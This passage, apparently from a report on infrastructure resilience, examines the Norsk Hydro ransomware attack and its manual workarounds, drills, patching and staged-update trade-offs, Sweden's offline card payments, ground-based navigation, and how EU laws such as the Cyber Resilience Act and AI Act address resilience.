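In December 2018, a Norsk Hydro employee opened an email attachment from a trusted customer. The conversation was genuine, but hackers had added malicious software to the attachment (Briggs, 2019, *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency*). Antivirus software found it a few days later, too late to stop the hackers from getting into the company's systems. On the night of 18 March 2019 they locked files across the company, which shut down more than 23,000 PCs and 3,000 servers, according to Idaho National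 Laboratory's *Precusor Analysis Report* (2022).

The company refused to pay. A ransom might have bought the key to the locked files, but the company would still have had to rebuild its systems to be sure the hackers had gone. It could rebuild because its backup system was independent of its main IT platform. If the hackers had been able to reach the backup through the same administrator accounts, they would probably have locked it too.

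Hydro reports that four of its five business areas produced close to normal amounts with laborious manual workarounds. It said in an early update that output at the fifth, Extruded Solutions, had fallen to about half of normal. According to AlCircle's *Hydro's Extruded Solutions division now runs at 70-80% capacity*, the division was at 60% on the first Monday after the attack and at 70% to 80% by the Wednesday.

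If the division ran at 50% for the first six days, 60% on the Monday and 75% for the next two days, it lost roughly 6 × 50 + 40 + 2 × 25 = 390 percentage-point days of production, close to the laboratory's worst case. Output also varied widely between plants. Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 27* shows that one unit, Building Systems, had restarted production only the day before and was at about 20%.

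The company put the cost of the first week at 300 to 350 million Norwegian kroner and the total at about 800 million. More than half therefore came later, when output was already recovering. Idaho National Laboratory says full recovery took more than a year.

The Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Ransomware taught key lessons*, based on interviews with two Hydro executives, gives the most useful account of what worked. National preparedness rules required Hydro to keep its hydropower systems separate from its IT platform, and those systems escaped the attack. The factories' machines were not directly connected to the platform either, so most could keep working for a while, but the factories had no order books or customer lists.

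A plant in Lichtervelde, Belgium, carried on almost as usual because its sales manager distrusted the computers and printed all the orders every Monday. Elsewhere, staff searched wastepaper baskets for printed customer data. The plant's printout could have been up to a week old, which was evidently recent enough, but a hospital would need to print its medication lists much more often.

The manual fallback was weaker than it looked because some machines were so heavily automated that no current employee had ever run them by hand. Retired workers came back to help. Bainbridge had predicted this loss of skill for the generations after the first. The company got through partly because people with the old skills were still alive and willing to return, which it can't count on in another 20 years. Halvor Molland, its head of communication, says some factories had gone too far with automation and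 that it makes sense to put back some manual controls.

The company's chief information officer told TIME that workers could make some simpler products by hand, but that more sophisticated ones require advanced automation. A company can prepare for such limits by deciding in advance which products or services matter most.

Most of this evidence comes from the company itself or from Microsoft, which helped with the recovery and published Briggs's article. Both had reasons to present the response as a success. But the executives also describe embarrassing failures, which makes their account more credible. The hydropower systems escaped, which is good evidence for separating networks, although power generation may also depend less on office software than filling thousands of individual orders does.

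### Drills

Hydro had detailed plans and had practised for a cyberattack, and Molland thinks the training helped it mobilise quickly. But the real attack hit most of the business in every country at once, which nobody had planned for. Staff couldn't use their printers, so they wrote warning signs by hand, and managers reported the crime to the police by text message.

A drill is more informative if it measures output as well as checking that people know the plan. The hospital laboratory could have its staff process samples by hand for six hours and count the results. If they complete 25 tests, their rate is 100 a day, and they need 400. To protect patients, they could work on duplicate samples while the computers handle the real ones. This would measure speed and accuracy, but not how staff cope when the telephones have failed too.

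Drills on live systems are risky. Goldstein notes that one of the outages of November 2026 began with a disaster recovery test. An organisation can limit this risk by disconnecting one ward or one warehouse at a time, but a small drill may miss the kind of company-wide problems that surprised Hydro.

### The patching dilemma

A patch, or software repair, closes a known flaw, but installing it too quickly may break something else and cause an outage. Waiting leaves the flaw open to attackers, so the right delay depends on how quickly they act.

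Suppose a break-in would cost a hospital $10 million and a faulty patch $500,000, and one patch in 25 is faulty. A one-day trial on a few computers catches 80% of these, and after two weeks other organisations have found all of them. The table shows the hospital's average loss per patch if the daily chance of a break-in through the unpatched flaw is 0.01% or 0.1%.

| Policy | Slow attackers (0.01% a day) | Fast attackers (0.1% a day) |
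| --- | --- | --- |
| Install at once | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Try it for one day first | $5,000 | $14,000 |
| Wait two weeks | $14,000 | $140,000 |

Waiting two weeks is better than installing at once if attackers are slow, but it is by far the worst policy if they are fast. The short trial is best in both columns, though installing at once would be better if the fast attackers were twice as fast. The numbers are invented, but they show why Goldstein's old habit of letting others install first made sense and why he now thinks it is too dangerous.

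In a staged update, the supplier sends the update to a small share of a fleet, watches for trouble, then sends it to the rest. CrowdStrike noticed the problem with its faulty July 2024 file within 78 minutes. If it had sent the file to 1% of computers first and waited two hours, about 85,000 might have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

The first group of robots to receive an update has to be large enough to reveal a fault. If an update makes one robot in 100 fail, a trial on 50 robots has only about a 40% chance of showing any failure, while a trial on 300 has about a 95% chance. The group also has to work in varied conditions, because a trial in one clean warehouse won't reveal a fault that appears only in the rain. Meanwhile, attackers can compare the old and new software to work out what the update fixes, so the robots still waiting for it may be in more danger than before.

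Another option is to disconnect the vulnerable system until a tested patch is ready. When the PHP flaws became public, the US National Security Agency told organisations to patch immediately or go offline, according to Goldstein. A hospital can disconnect its robots only if its porters can do the work, so a good manual fallback also makes patching less risky.

Staff don't always have time to do this carefully. Goldstein cites a 2026 KPMG survey in which 62% of US technology leaders said that pressure to deliver quickly and cheaply had forced trade-offs in areas including security. He wants companies to spend as much on stability and security as on AI, which is hard to justify as a general rule. His other recommendation, that someone who understands the system should approve each change before it goes live, is easier to defend.

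### Card payments without a network

Sweden relies heavily on cards, so a failure of data networks could stop people from buying food. On 1 July 2026, the country introduced offline card payments as a fallback for buying food, medicines and fuel. The central bank says the aim is to keep these purchases possible through disruptions of up to seven days (Riksbank, *Offline card payments*, 2026).

Normally, a shop's terminal asks the customer's bank to approve each purchase. The Riksbank's *Offline payments* explains what happens when it can't:

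1. The customer inserts the card and enters the PIN.
2. The card's own chip approves the purchase, up to a set amount.
3. The terminal stores the transaction.
4. When the connection returns, the terminal sends the stored transactions for payment.

The chip keeps a running total of offline spending, which resets the next time the bank approves a purchase online. If the limit were 3,000 kronor, a customer who had spent 2,400 offline could spend another 600. Under the agreement, banks should set the limit high enough to cover a household's essential shopping for a week.

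During an outage, the bank can't check the customer's balance, so someone has to bear the risk that the customer has no money. Under the Riksbank's *Increased possibilities to make offline card payments in Sweden* (2025), the bank that issued the card bears this risk for purchases up to at least 2,000 kronor (about €200). Otherwise, shops might refuse offline card payments just when people need them. Terminals must also try to get online approval first, which makes the arrangement harder to abuse.

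The scheme covers most adults with Visa or Mastercard cards from seven card issuers. Contactless and phone payments don't work offline, so anyone who has left the physical card at home or forgotten the PIN can't use it. The scheme also leaves out people under 18, and adults who don't qualify for an overdraft and so can get only cards that require online approval. People with the least money are therefore among those most likely to need another way to pay.

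The Riksbank's announcement includes no cost figure and no results from a real disruption. The scheme uses existing chip technology, but it still costs money because banks have to update or replace cards, and shops and payment companies have to change terminals. A useful test would be to disconnect the terminals in a few towns for an hour and count how many customers could still pay.

The fallback shares parts with the system it backs up. Its two card networks and several payment companies all use the same chip standard, and every terminal needs electricity. When Spain and Portugal lost power in April 2025, many shops could accept only cash.

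Cash fails for different reasons, so it is a valuable second fallback. Svensk Handel's *Acceptans av kontanter som betalmedel* (2026), a survey by the Swedish retailers' association, found that 85% of 300 shops still accepted cash, a slightly smaller share than in 2023. That is encouraging, though it doesn't show how many customers carry cash.

### Navigation from the ground

Ground transmitters can provide position and time without satellites, and their main advantage is a stronger signal. Radio signals weaken with the square of distance, so a transmitter 200 kilometres away delivers a signal about 10,000 times stronger than an equally powerful satellite 20,000 kilometres away. Ground stations can also use far more power than satellites. A jammer would have to be correspondingly stronger, which would make it expensive and easy to find.

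The best-known design, eLoran, sends low-frequency signals from tall masts. Its accuracy is typically in the tens of metres, or somewhat better with local corrections. This is enough to warn a ship that its satellite position is badly wrong, but not enough to keep a driverless car in its lane. eLoran can also deliver accurate time to phone networks and power grids. It needs new receivers, covers only areas within range of its masts, and relies on a small number of large sites that an enemy could attack.

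Airliners can already use shorter-range radio beacons, so the cheapest improvement for them may be practice, which the Boeing 747 pilots in Casner and colleagues' study lacked.

### What EU law requires

Four EU laws cover parts of this problem.

| Law | When it applies | What it requires | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting since 11 September 2026, most other duties from 11 December 2027 | Secure design, repair of flaws, reports of attacks | Most products already on the market, cars, certified aircraft |
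| Machinery Regulation | From 20 January 2027 | Emergency stops, safe behaviour when power or networks fail, protection against tampering | Cars, aircraft, military and police machines, most household appliances |
| AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products | Robustness against errors and attacks | Most machinery, which will get separate rules |
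| Critical Entities Resilience Directive | National rules since October 2024 | Risk assessments and measures to keep essential services going | Cybersecurity, which a separate directive covers |

The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and hardware that connects to another device or a network, as McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act* explains, so it applies to most robots. Since September, manufacturers have had to report severe incidents and flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, according to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) from Ireland's cybersecurity agency, the NCSC. They must send a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours. SharkNinja's vacuum flaw would probably not have triggered this duty, because there was no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

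Older robots get much less protection. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* says that products on the market before 11 December 2027 generally fall under the main rules only if someone substantially modifies them later. The reporting duty still applies to them, even after the manufacturer has stopped supporting them. A company may therefore have to report that hackers are taking over an old robot but have no duty under this law to repair it.

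The Machinery Regulation covers factory arms and hospital delivery robots. It excludes most robot vacuums, because they are household appliances, and probably any version of the Vision 60 robot dog that Ghost Robotics designed specially for armed forces. TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* notes that the old and new rules never apply at the same time, so machines placed on the market up to 19 January 2027 have to meet only the old ones.

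The parts on tampering are contested. In CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026), manufacturers asked for a delay, arguing that the requirements were unclear and that technical standards would not arrive until late 2026. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed the delay, and the law as of late May 2026 did not include one. The manufacturers' concern about the standards is reasonable, but a delay would also let them sell more robots with weak protection, many of which would stay in use for years.

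The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, comes closest to covering the attacks on trained models described earlier. Its rules for high-risk systems specifically mention poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. But *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these rules from August 2026 and stopped most of the act from applying directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, a new delivery robot has to meet general rules against tampering, but none written specifically for adversarial patches or backdoors.

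Where the AI Act applies directly, it exempts models already on sale. If a company sells one unit of an AI surgical robot before the deadline, it can generally keep selling the same model afterwards, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. The exemption spares manufacturers from recertifying old products, but it also gives them a reason not to fix a weak design.

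The Critical Entities Resilience Directive covers services such as energy, transport, health, water and food. EU countries had until 17 July 2026 to identify the organisations whose failure would seriously disrupt these services. Each organisation has nine months from its official notice to assess its risks, and one more month to put measures in place to prevent incidents, limit damage and restore service. These measures can include alternative supply chains, training and exercises.

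The directive comes closest to requiring resilience as defined here, but it sets no common minimum output or recovery time. A hospital could have an approved plan and still be unable to run 400 urgent tests a day without its computers. National regulators could set a minimum for each critical function and require organisations to show in a drill that they can meet it.
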